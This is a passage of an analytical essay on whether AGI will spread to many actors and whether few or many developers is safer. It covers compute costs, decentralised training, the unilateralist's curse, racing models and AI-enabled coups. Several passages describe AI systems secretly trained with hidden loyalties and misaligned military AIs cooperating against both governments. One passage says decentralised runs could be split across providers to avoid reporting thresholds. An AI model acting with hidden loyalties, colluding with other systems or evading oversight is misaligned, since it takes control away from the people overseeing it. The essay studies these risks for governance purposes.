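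If costs keep falling at that rate, a run that costs $100 million today will cost $10,000 in about ten years. If AGI takes 100 times as much compute as that run, its cost will take about 15 years to fall that far. But the rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The $100 million run would fall to $10,000 in four years at the tenfold rate, 13 years at twofold, and less than two and a half years at fiftyfold. So "almost anyone" may well be right eventually, but whether "soon after" is right depends on this rate.

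Rising chip prices could lengthen the wait. The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown by about 30 percent a year, so the 30 percent rise in rental prices in early 2026 cancelled roughly a year of progress. In most markets the biggest buyers eventually gain little from buying more, which leaves supply for everyone else. That might not happen if AI systems can do the work of researchers, because a lab could keep finding profitable work for each additional chip and outbid smaller buyers indefinitely. But high demand leads manufacturers to produce more, and production costs tend to fall with experience, so scarcity seems more likely to delay cheap compute than to prevent it.

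### Are the methods simple once found?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that language-model training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10, and they estimated that others described in the literature reduced it by less than another factor of 10.

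Two ideas seem to explain most of the rest: the switch from LSTMs (an older network design) to transformers, and the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Both save more compute in larger training runs. Even in these small experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. When the results are extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the two ideas account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured logarithmically.

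This is good evidence that important methods can be simple, since both ideas are published and free to use. But most of the benefit went to developers with a lot of compute. It also makes past progress a less reliable guide for small developers, because they have already switched to transformers and cannot make the same saving twice. The extrapolation is bold, though, because the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusion concerns runs about 100,000 times larger.

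Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Epoch AI suspects that it accounts for most of the recent efficiency gains, and notes that one supplier of training data, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. A small group can't reproduce that much expert work from a published paper, but it can get some of the benefit from distillation or from free datasets, as nanochat did. Byrnes guesses that better data cut nanochat's cost by a factor of eight, better learning algorithms by five, cheaper hardware by six and more efficient use of hardware by 2.5.

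Labs with plenty of compute have made most of the biggest breakthroughs, such as the transformer and reasoning models. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute behind 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models, and found that a team with only eight H100s could have developed half of them. However, the compute behind the more demanding innovations has doubled every year, and a frontier model needs those too. Small groups can therefore contribute many of the innovations in a frontier model, but they can't build or test the full model themselves.

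Keeping new methods secret might not help the leaders much either, because anyone who gets more chips also gets more out of the methods everyone already knows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the pattern Gundlach and colleagues found as moderate evidence that efforts to limit algorithmic progress will fail if compute keeps growing.

### Is the know-how really widespread?

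If competent engineers lacked only money, well-funded newcomers should catch up quickly. xAI caught up, going from its founding in 2023 to Grok 3's very large training run in less than two years. But it started with researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI, so it shows what money and experienced people can achieve together. Aramco could pay for a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP but did not become a leading developer. These cases fit Luan's view, that experience of frontier training is rare, better than the view that the whole recipe is common knowledge.

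Team size is a weaker obstacle than the long author list of Google's Gemini 2.5 report suggests. Nine people wrote a 2026 report on a model with 72 billion parameters, about the size of Meta's largest Llama 2 model of 2023. A small, skilled team can now repeat what a large company did three years earlier. AI agents that do the engineering will probably help such teams further, although the agents tested in 2026 still lacked the judgement to run a research project.

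A team of about ten people, none from a frontier lab, would settle the question if it matched a leading model within a year or two for a few million dollars and without distilling from that model. None of the followers described earlier comes close to meeting all those conditions.

### A new method that needs little hardware

All these calculations assume that AGI will come from something like today's language models. Byrnes rejects that assumption in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and that developers are making up for its absence with vast amounts of compute and engineering.

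His main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is rather small. Yet people with that one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Nobody knows how the cortex works. If someone found out, Byrnes expects the following:

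- Human-level AGI could run on about one gaming graphics card, and training it from scratch would take about a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022.
- Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years.
- Tens of thousands of actors around the world could train such a system once the method was known.

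The table shows how much this would change the cost. The first row uses a thousandth of the roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Google used for PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022. The second uses a rough estimate of the computation in a human lifetime, from a reader's reply to *Foom and Doom 1*. The costs are for H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, rented for $1.50 to $3 an hour each.

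| Training run | FLOP | H100 hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI, by Byrnes's estimate | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 1,750 | $2,600–$5,300 |
| One human lifetime of computation | 3 × 10²³ | 210,000 | $320,000–$630,000 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 320 million | $480 million–$970 million |

A hobbyist could afford the first run, and a small company could afford the second. Both figures are guesses about what a brain does, and they differ by a factor of more than 100.

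Byrnes argues that such a powerful method could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier, but he points to exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He adds that a problem can be very hard and still have an elegant answer. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when he wrote in 2025, despite a $1 million prize.

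Language models might also find the new method before people do, and the labs with the most chips could run the most copies to look for it. Byrnes doubts this because he expects language models to remain research tools, like programming libraries, and never become autonomous researchers.

Readers of the post raised other doubts. Several new network designs, including Mamba and xLSTM, match the transformer without clearly beating it. One reader concluded that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the bottleneck might be the whole approach, as Byrnes would predict. A third pointed out that neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding a core algorithm, so there was little reason to expect one within a decade. The best answer is that cheap experiments at the scale of a human lifetime are new, though the reader who made this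 point thought it could not justify more than about a 25 percent chance within ten years without other evidence.

It is also unclear why the new method would go from useless to superhuman so fast. Early versions might be so inefficient that they need a data centre, in which case large companies would have them first. Byrnes replies that a slow transition needs some bottleneck that lasts through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot see what it would be. He also argues that, apart from the transformer, core learning algorithms for language models have improved only about tenfold since 2018, which suggests to him that researchers quickly get close to the limit of a new approach. He admits that he is not an expert on training language models and that the analogy is weak evidence.

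A new kind of learning program that beat transformers on a desktop computer, by a margin that grew with scale, would be strong evidence for Byrnes's view. So would language models that stopped improving despite far more compute and better data. He would be wrong if a system built on language models could do what he says they never will, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. So far, language models have kept beating forecasts, and no brain-like program does anything comparable. The possibility that a small group could build AGI deserves some weight because it would greatly increase the number of actors able to do so, but it is a poor basis for a central estimate.

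Even if Byrnes is right about the hardware, tens of thousands of actors might never get to use the method. He expects the first superintelligence to be able to crush or absorb its competitors, possibly before anyone else has finished training one.

### Pooling computers over the internet

People who cannot afford a data centre could combine their machines. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this decentralised training, in which many independent owners contribute computers and, at least in principle, no central body controls the run. They distinguish it from distributed training, where one company coordinates a run across several of its data centres.

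The main technical problem is communication. In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works on its own share of the data, and exchanges its proposed changes to the model with the other groups after every step. This exchange is quick inside a data centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years, because each of its 235,000 updates would need eight days.

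Low-communication methods reduce the traffic in two ways. First, each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing anything. DiLoCo, published in 2023, allows up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. Second, participants send only the largest changes, in rounded form, and save the rest to add to later messages.

The largest run completed by March 2026 used both. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Participants exchanged changes every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 numbers they sent only the 64 largest, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position, where an uncompressed number takes 32 bits:

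compression = (4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

A full set of changes for this model would take almost 11 hours to upload at 60 megabits per second, a typical home speed. The compressed version would take four to five minutes.

Strangers can also cheat or make mistakes. A program called Gauntlet tested whether a participant's changes improved the model's predictions, and whether they helped most on the data the participant was supposed to use. If not, the participant had probably copied someone else's work, and Gauntlet gave them a negative score. Honest contributors earned rewards through a blockchain.

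The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for the largest Llama 2 model, though it did worse on some other tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judges that it would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned for 2026. Each of the roughly 20 participants in its training needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, more than a hobbyist is likely to have. Pluralis-8B, described in *Agora* (2026), was more open to participants with ordinary hardware. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. No contributor had to hold the whole model, because the system split the model's layers between machines.

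Training Grok 3 took nearly 1,000 times as much compute as training Covenant-72B and about 18,000 times as much as training Pluralis-8B. But the compute used in decentralised runs has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that they will.

The difficulty is finding enough computers. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the largest precedent. At its peak it could have carried out about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, although Kryś and colleagues warn that its raw speed does not translate directly to AI training. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same amount spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its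 participants, and a decentralised AI project would need a comparable source of income. Training also becomes less efficient as participants are added. Going from one participant to eight loses the equivalent of a third of the compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result.

Large companies can use all of these methods too. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a ten-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A technique that lets volunteers combine 400 chips also lets a hyperscaler combine several enormous data centres, over much faster connections. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the hyperscalers to stay ahead.

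Decentralised training does more to weaken oversight than to close the gap. A group could split a run between several cloud companies so that none of them saw a job large enough to report. Participants in INTELLECT-1, an earlier decentralised run, exchanged data only once every 38 minutes, and such infrequent communication makes a split run harder to spot. Still, a volunteer network doesn't give one person the power to build AGI, because its organisers need hundreds of people or companies to keep contributing, and any of them can leave.

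### Running a copy

A small group would find it much easier to run someone else's AGI than to build its own. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so five servers with eight chips each can hold Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights, with some room left for its working data. Renting all 40 chips costs $60 to $120 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s.

If a lab published the weights of an AGI of similar size, or a thief posted them online, thousands of small organisations could run it within days. They would not need to understand how it worked or wait for training to become cheaper. An individual with modest savings could rent enough hardware to run it for a few days at a time. This is the most plausible way for a small group to get AGI soon after the first developer.

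The group could also train its copy further. Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers better than pretraining does, because most of the work is generating attempts at a task, which machines can do separately. The start-up Prime Intellect used volunteers' computers this way to further train an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The resulting model, INTELLECT-2, seems to have performed worse than the original, though the decentralised method may not be the cause.

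Small users would still be unable to run a model on as many tasks as large ones. Kryś and colleagues note that running a model for millions of tasks takes specialised hardware that most actors cannot afford and that usually sits in large data centres, where a government can find it and order the owner to switch it off. Developers are working on peer-to-peer networks for both training and running models, and a fully decentralised network would have no operator whom a government could order to shut it down.

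## Is the world safer with few capable actors or many?

Suppose that each actor able to build AGI has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with it, and that one such act would be enough. If n actors decide independently, the probability that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that all of them refrain. If p is 5 percent, the total risk is 23 percent with five actors, roughly the number of leading labs, and 64 percent with 20. To keep the total below 10 percent, p would have to be below 2.1 percent for five actors, 0.5 percent for 20 and about 0.01 percent for 1,000.

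The 5 percent is only an illustration, but for any p above zero each extra actor raises the risk, and with enough of them a catastrophe is nearly certain. Bergal also judged, without using the formula, that AGI seems much more likely to end in existential disaster if more than a few well-resourced actors can create it. But the formula leaves out anything the other actors could do to stop the one who acts, as well as the danger that an actor without rivals might pose.

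### The most optimistic actor decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the risk grows with the number of actors even if all of them want what is best for everyone. For example, several labs might be deciding whether to release a powerful system that would do more harm than good. Each lab estimates the system's value honestly, but some estimates are too high. If any lab can release the system alone, the one with the highest estimate decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

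In their model, each actor's estimate is the true value V plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, an actor wrongly judges a harmful project to be good with probability p = 1 − F(−V), which goes into the formula above. If a project has a value of −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor has a 16 percent chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50 percent with four actors, 58 percent with five and 97 percent with 20. More actors also make it more likely that someone carries out a good project, but there is less to gain, because with a value of +1, one actor would already go ahead 84 percent of the time.

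The clearest historical example that Bostrom and colleagues give is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many landowners could have introduced wild rabbits, but in 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The hydrogen bomb is a more debatable case. Probably only four governments knew its mechanism until the late 1970s, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm.

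Actors who know about the curse can allow for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Suppose the values of possible projects are normally distributed around zero, with the same spread as the errors in actors' estimates. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. If two actors could carry out a project, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, only if it is above 1.

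The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains why a rational actor would be this cautious without talking to the others. The actor's decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead, and in that case the others probably saw something they disliked. In the post's example, 15 researchers could each publish a risky paper, and their impressions of it are right 75 percent of the time. If they all act on their impressions, a harmful paper comes out 99 percent of the time. If they reason strategically, each researcher with a favourable impression publishes only about 15 percent of the time, and the chance of a harmful paper coming out falls to 43 percent. A majority vote would reduce it to 2 percent. Coordination therefore reduces the risk far more than individual caution does, and it is easier for five labs than for 500.

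Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but thinks societies usually manage the problem. For example, a chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later tests check for dangers. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and names future AI as an example of all three.

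The same logic applies in reverse when a project needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic actor can block it even if it is worthwhile. A treaty to halt dangerous AI development might need every capable state to join, so each additional capable state would make both a reckless launch and a failed treaty more likely.

Deferring to the group has its own risks. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a fair vote might have included the public as well as officials with security clearance. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) also warned that better coordination could strengthen groups that already have too much power. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses,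 who do less damage if any of them may walk out. A few AI companies that learned to act together would be better at restraining their most reckless member, but also at imposing their wishes on everyone else.

### When actors make the same mistakes

The assumption most likely to fail for AI labs is that their errors are independent. The labs hire from the same small group of researchers and use similar methods and the same safety tests, so they may all overlook the same danger.

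Shared errors reduce the chance that at least one actor is wrong. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) gives an example with two beliefs, each with a 20 percent chance of being wrong. At least one belief is wrong 36 percent of the time if the errors are independent, but only 20 percent of the time if they always occur together. The table applies the same idea to actors who each have a 5 percent chance of acting, using a standard model in which a common factor influences every decision.

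| Correlation between actors | At least one of five acts | At least one of 20 acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 23% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 34% |
| 1 (identical) | 5% | 5% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the risk with 20 actors is about half of what the simple formula gives. But correlation also makes the actors worse at checking each other. In Beaumaster and Schrater's example, it raises the chance that both beliefs are wrong from 4 percent to 20 percent. Shared errors are harmful if one alert lab would be enough to warn the rest of a danger, because when one lab misses the danger, the others probably miss it too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. Fourteen independent advisers would all be wrong on about one question in 20 million, compared with about one in 66 at a correlation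 of 0.5.

AI systems do make many of the same mistakes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, asked 28 language models to approve or reject items such as factual claims and computer programs. Errors by open-weight models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6, and repeated answers from the same model were nearly identical. The study tested models on set questions, so it doesn't show how similarly the labs' managers think. But if labs relied on their models to judge whether the next system was safe, ten companies might provide little more protection than one or two.

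### Why racing reduces safety

The curse arises among actors who share a goal. Competition adds another danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AGI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AGI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

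A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. Teams with e = 0 don't mind who wins, and teams with e = 1 find a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Consider first a race in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut also makes the team's own victory more dangerous, and a team that expects to win only one time in n has less to lose from that. The more teams there are, the more attractive it is to take risks. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone, each team sets

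s = μ ÷ (n × e)

or s = 1 if this comes to more than 1.

When every team's capability is public, the leader can keep its safety level s as high as its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At any higher level, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. The lead usually shrinks as the number of teams grows. With μ = 2, it averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.18 with ten.

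The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from the equilibria of the model.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities increases the danger. Teams take the most precautions when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leading team has more reason to cut safety when it knows a rival is close behind, and a team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. Taken literally, this is an argument against publishing test scores that show how close the labs are, although regulators and the public need those scores for other reasons.

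The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If capability varies much more than safety does (μ = 10), five teams without information take every precaution, and the risk with public information is 22 percent. Weak enmity between teams also lowers the risk, and can even reverse the effect of adding teams. With μ = 1, e = 0.1 and teams that know only their own capability, going from two teams to three reduces the risk from 39 to 38 percent, because the best of three teams is usually more capable and can take more precautions. The model also leaves out regulators, customers who prefer safe products and any prize for coming second. Its percentages are not forecasts, but it gives a good reason to expect that more competitors will increase the pressure to cut precautions.

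### A vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes an extreme version of the argument about numbers. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, but Bostrom attributes this to luck, because nobody checks a ball's colour before drawing it.

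Nuclear weapons might have been what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Making a nuclear weapon takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which almost no one except states can obtain. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 people who wanted to.

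According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, or work together reliably to solve global problems. Motives also vary so much that some people would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of half of world economic output for more than a decade.

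AGI would be a black ball of this kind if many people could run it and it helped attackers more than defenders. But Bostrom also describes technologies that would reward whichever great power struck first, and two states with such a technology would be enough for disaster. Reducing the number of capable actors therefore protects against some black balls but not others.

Bostrom considers four responses: restricting dangerous technologies, changing people's motives, creating policing that can stop almost any individual, and establishing strong global government. The last two would be the most general, but Bostrom acknowledges that they would require surveillance and central authority on a scale that could also support a permanent tyranny. How much power the world should give a few to control the many depends on whether a black ball exists, and Bostrom doesn't try to prove that one does.

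### Would the culprit be weak or powerful?

Biologists and security researchers have argued for years over whether to worry more about states or lone attackers. In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson addressed the question using a risk chain, a series of independent steps an actor must complete to release a biological agent. More powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but there are far fewer of them.

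In a simplified version, suppose that ten powerful actors succeed at each step 90 percent of the time, that 10,000 weak ones succeed 30 percent of the time, and that all of them try.

| Steps | Expected successes, powerful actors | Expected successes, weak actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 270 | 97% |
| 6 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 58% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.06 | 2% |

Each additional step eliminates a far larger share of weak actors than of powerful ones. If there are many steps, the culprit is probably powerful, even though weak actors outnumber powerful ones a thousand to one. If technology removes some of the steps, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits. Sandberg and Nelson find the same pattern when they replace the two groups with a continuous range from weak to powerful.

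A single very hard step can change which actors pose the greatest threat. Montague (2023) points out that Sandberg and Nelson said this might invalidate their conclusion. In the three-step example, adding a step that powerful actors pass half the time and weak actors pass 1 percent of the time cuts the weak actors' share from 97 to 43 percent. The original result, which Montague summarises as numerous weak actors being the bulk of the danger, holds only when the steps are few or easy.

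Researchers still disagree about which case applies to biology. The post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes most of the risk to people and groups with few resources. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare so far mainly because it is technically difficult, a barrier that AI could reduce. In an article quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Nelson and Rebecca Hersman have since warned that the focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

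For AGI, the answer depends on whether someone must build a system to misuse it or only run it. Training a frontier model takes many hard steps, so the first actor to misuse a system it built would almost certainly be a large company or a state. Someone who runs a published or stolen copy skips nearly all of those steps. Misuse may still be difficult, since AI can provide a plan for a weapon but not the materials. Keeping dangerous weights from spreading and guarding the remaining physical steps would therefore reduce the risk from weak actors more than limiting the number of labs would.

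### How a few could seize power

Having only a few actors is also dangerous, because those who control AGI may be able to use it against everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize a government have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers, police and officials, who can stop them by refusing in large enough numbers. If AI systems do this work, a small group may need almost no one else's cooperation.

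Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. The head of a state or company could openly replace people with AI systems that obey one person. Someone could secretly train loyalty into systems that appear to serve the public, and that loyalty might survive as the systems helped build their successors or spread into the armed forces. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They recommend rules against using AI to help with coups, outside audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions.

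A company might also outgrow the state that is supposed to regulate it. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous capability gap. With training efficiency tripling and a lab's compute quadrupling every year, a three-month lead gives a lab 12^(1/4), or about 1.9, times its rival's effective compute. If AI made efficiency improve ten times as fast while compute grew at its old rate, the same lead would give it 3^(10/4) × 4^(1/4), or about 22, times as much.

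At that point, the leader's AI might be the only one good enough to defend against attacks by that same AI. Governments and armies would have to rely on a system whose loyalty the company had chosen. Or the company could keep the system to itself and develop weapons that threatened even the American military.

This argument depends on how much AI speeds up research, which is still uncertain. The state also still has strong means of control. The American government forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, and it could cut off a lab's chips. One reader of Cotra's post thought it more likely that the government would partly or completely take over AI companies. That would remove the threat from a private company but add the AI to the power the state already has.

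Keeping several companies at the same level would be a safeguard, but Cotra notes that it would be hard to arrange and that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. She prefers requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outsiders would have to verify that companies did both. Selling the best models immediately would also make them available to more people who might misuse them.

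Having several companies may not provide much of a check if their AI systems fail in the same way. Cotra expects rival systems to be trained in broadly similar ways. She thinks misaligned American and Chinese military systems might cooperate against both governments, even if they had different goals.

### One project or several?

Some proposals would merge Western AGI development into a single project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this with keeping several projects.

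| Issue | One Western project | Several Western projects |
|---|---|---|
| Racing in the West | Little, apart from rivalry between teams | More, though regulation can limit it and companies may compete on safety |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead, but China might centralise too | No merger to provoke a Chinese response |
| Concentration of power | High, with close ties to the government | Lower, since rivals can expose abuses and compete to sell access |
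| Theft of models | Stronger defences, but a more tempting target | More systems to defend |

A longer lead could reduce racing with China because the United States could slow down at the most dangerous stage without falling behind. But a merger would take time and create bureaucracy, and a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause. The effect on theft is also unclear. One project could have better security, but it would attract more determined attacks, and if it grew large enough, it would have as many employees and buildings to protect as several smaller ones.

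Forethought considers the effect on power clearer. When several companies compete, they have to sell good products cheaply to survive, so the rest of the world gets access to advanced AI. A single project could promise the same access, and lawmakers could write checks and balances into its charter. But once the project had great power and no competitors, little might stop it from breaking its promise and ignoring its charter. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly for this reason, but it stresses that the answer is very uncertain.

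Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests spreading ownership instead of multiplying projects. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares. Foreign powers would then have a stake in the company's success and less reason to race against it. Bostrom calculates that a nationalised American project would distribute ownership more unequally than a company with global shareholders. The national project would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything. This holds even if all Americans shared equally, because the other 96 percent of humanity would have nothing. Bostrom's estimate for world share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92.

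However, people can have a share of the profits without a matching share of control. Bostrom's example includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000 votes each, which might go to founders. If 1 percent of the shares were special and the rest were ordinary, the holders of the special shares would have 91 percent of the votes. Such a company could spread wealth widely and still leave its most important decisions to a few people.

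Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better. Several would compete away more of the profits, which would benefit customers. But a company's refusal to sell a harmful product would achieve less if a rival could sell it instead. Anyone who wants the leading developer to be able to hold back therefore has a reason to keep the number of companies very small.

Based on the earlier models, a few developers look safer than either one or many, provided that they don't share the same blind spots and that regulators can limit the race between them. Most of the protection against a seizure of power probably comes from the second and third independent developers, since even one capable rival can inspect the leader's systems, expose abuses and offer governments an alternative. A tenth adds much less of this protection, but it adds another chance of a reckless decision.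 The argument is weakest where the developers are closely matched and hostile, because in the race model even two or three such teams can be dangerous.

### Would a slowdown entrench the largest labs?

In September 2026, proposals to slow AI development turned this question into a practical dispute. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported critics' warning that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate the frontier labs' power just as many others were trying to catch up.

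Whether the critics are right depends on who a slowdown would restrict. If only the leaders stopped training better models, their lead would shrink. During a one-year freeze, a company with a tenth of their compute could catch up if its budget kept quadrupling every year, and more actors would then have the most capable permitted systems. Supporters of a slowdown who also want few capable actors would have to restrict the followers too.

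Freezing everyone at their current level would entrench the leaders more than setting one ceiling for all. Smaller companies could not overtake the leaders by building something better, and customers would have little reason to switch. With a single ceiling, followers could still reach it, and the resulting competition would reduce the leaders' profits.

How the rules treat hardware could matter more than either. If they stopped training but let companies keep buying chips, the leaders could use their revenue to build a much larger stock and resume training with a wider lead when the freeze ended. Expensive licences and safety tests could also widen their lead, since the largest companies can pay for them most easily.

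*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that competition would prevent a "digital monoculture" and make the United States more resilient to technological surprises. This is another form of the case for independent errors, and it gives regulators a reason to protect smaller developers. But exempting them from safety rules would let the least supervised companies approach the frontier. Regulators could instead apply the same limits to any system with the same dangerous capabilities and help smaller companies pay for testing. They could also limit how many chips the leading companies accumulate during a freeze, though that would require much closer monitoring of data centres than governments have now.

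## How have scientists' norms worked in other dangerous fields?

Besides limiting how many people can do something dangerous, a society can try to make each of them less likely to do it. Professions do this partly through norms, the standards of conduct that members expect of each other, whether or not the law requires them. Nuclear physics, microbiology and computer security have all relied on norms, with mixed results, to prevent insider misuse, which is the harmful use of a technology by someone with legitimate access to it or expertise in it.

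### How norms act

Norms affect who joins a field. A laboratory known for curing disease attracts people who want to cure disease, and a supervisor who cares about conduct can turn away a worrying applicant. Training teaches newcomers what their colleagues would never do. Colleagues are also best placed to notice a missing sample or a strange question, and norms influence whether they report it.

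Norms also influence whether colleagues refuse to help. Suppose a plan needs three accomplices, and each colleague independently has a 10 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that the first three people asked all agree is one in 1,000, and anyone who refuses now knows about the plan and could report it.

Other norms make misuse easier. Scientists expect each other to publish, which makes dangerous findings available to anyone who can understand them. They trust each other, so they share samples and keys and may be ashamed to suspect a friend. And a shared cause, such as defending the country, can make work the profession would normally condemn feel like a duty.

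### Why a growing field needs stronger norms

Suppose one expert in 10,000 would misuse a skill at some point in their career.

expected misusers = number of experts × misuse rate

| Experts | Expected misusers at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of at least one | Misuse rate that keeps the expected number at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

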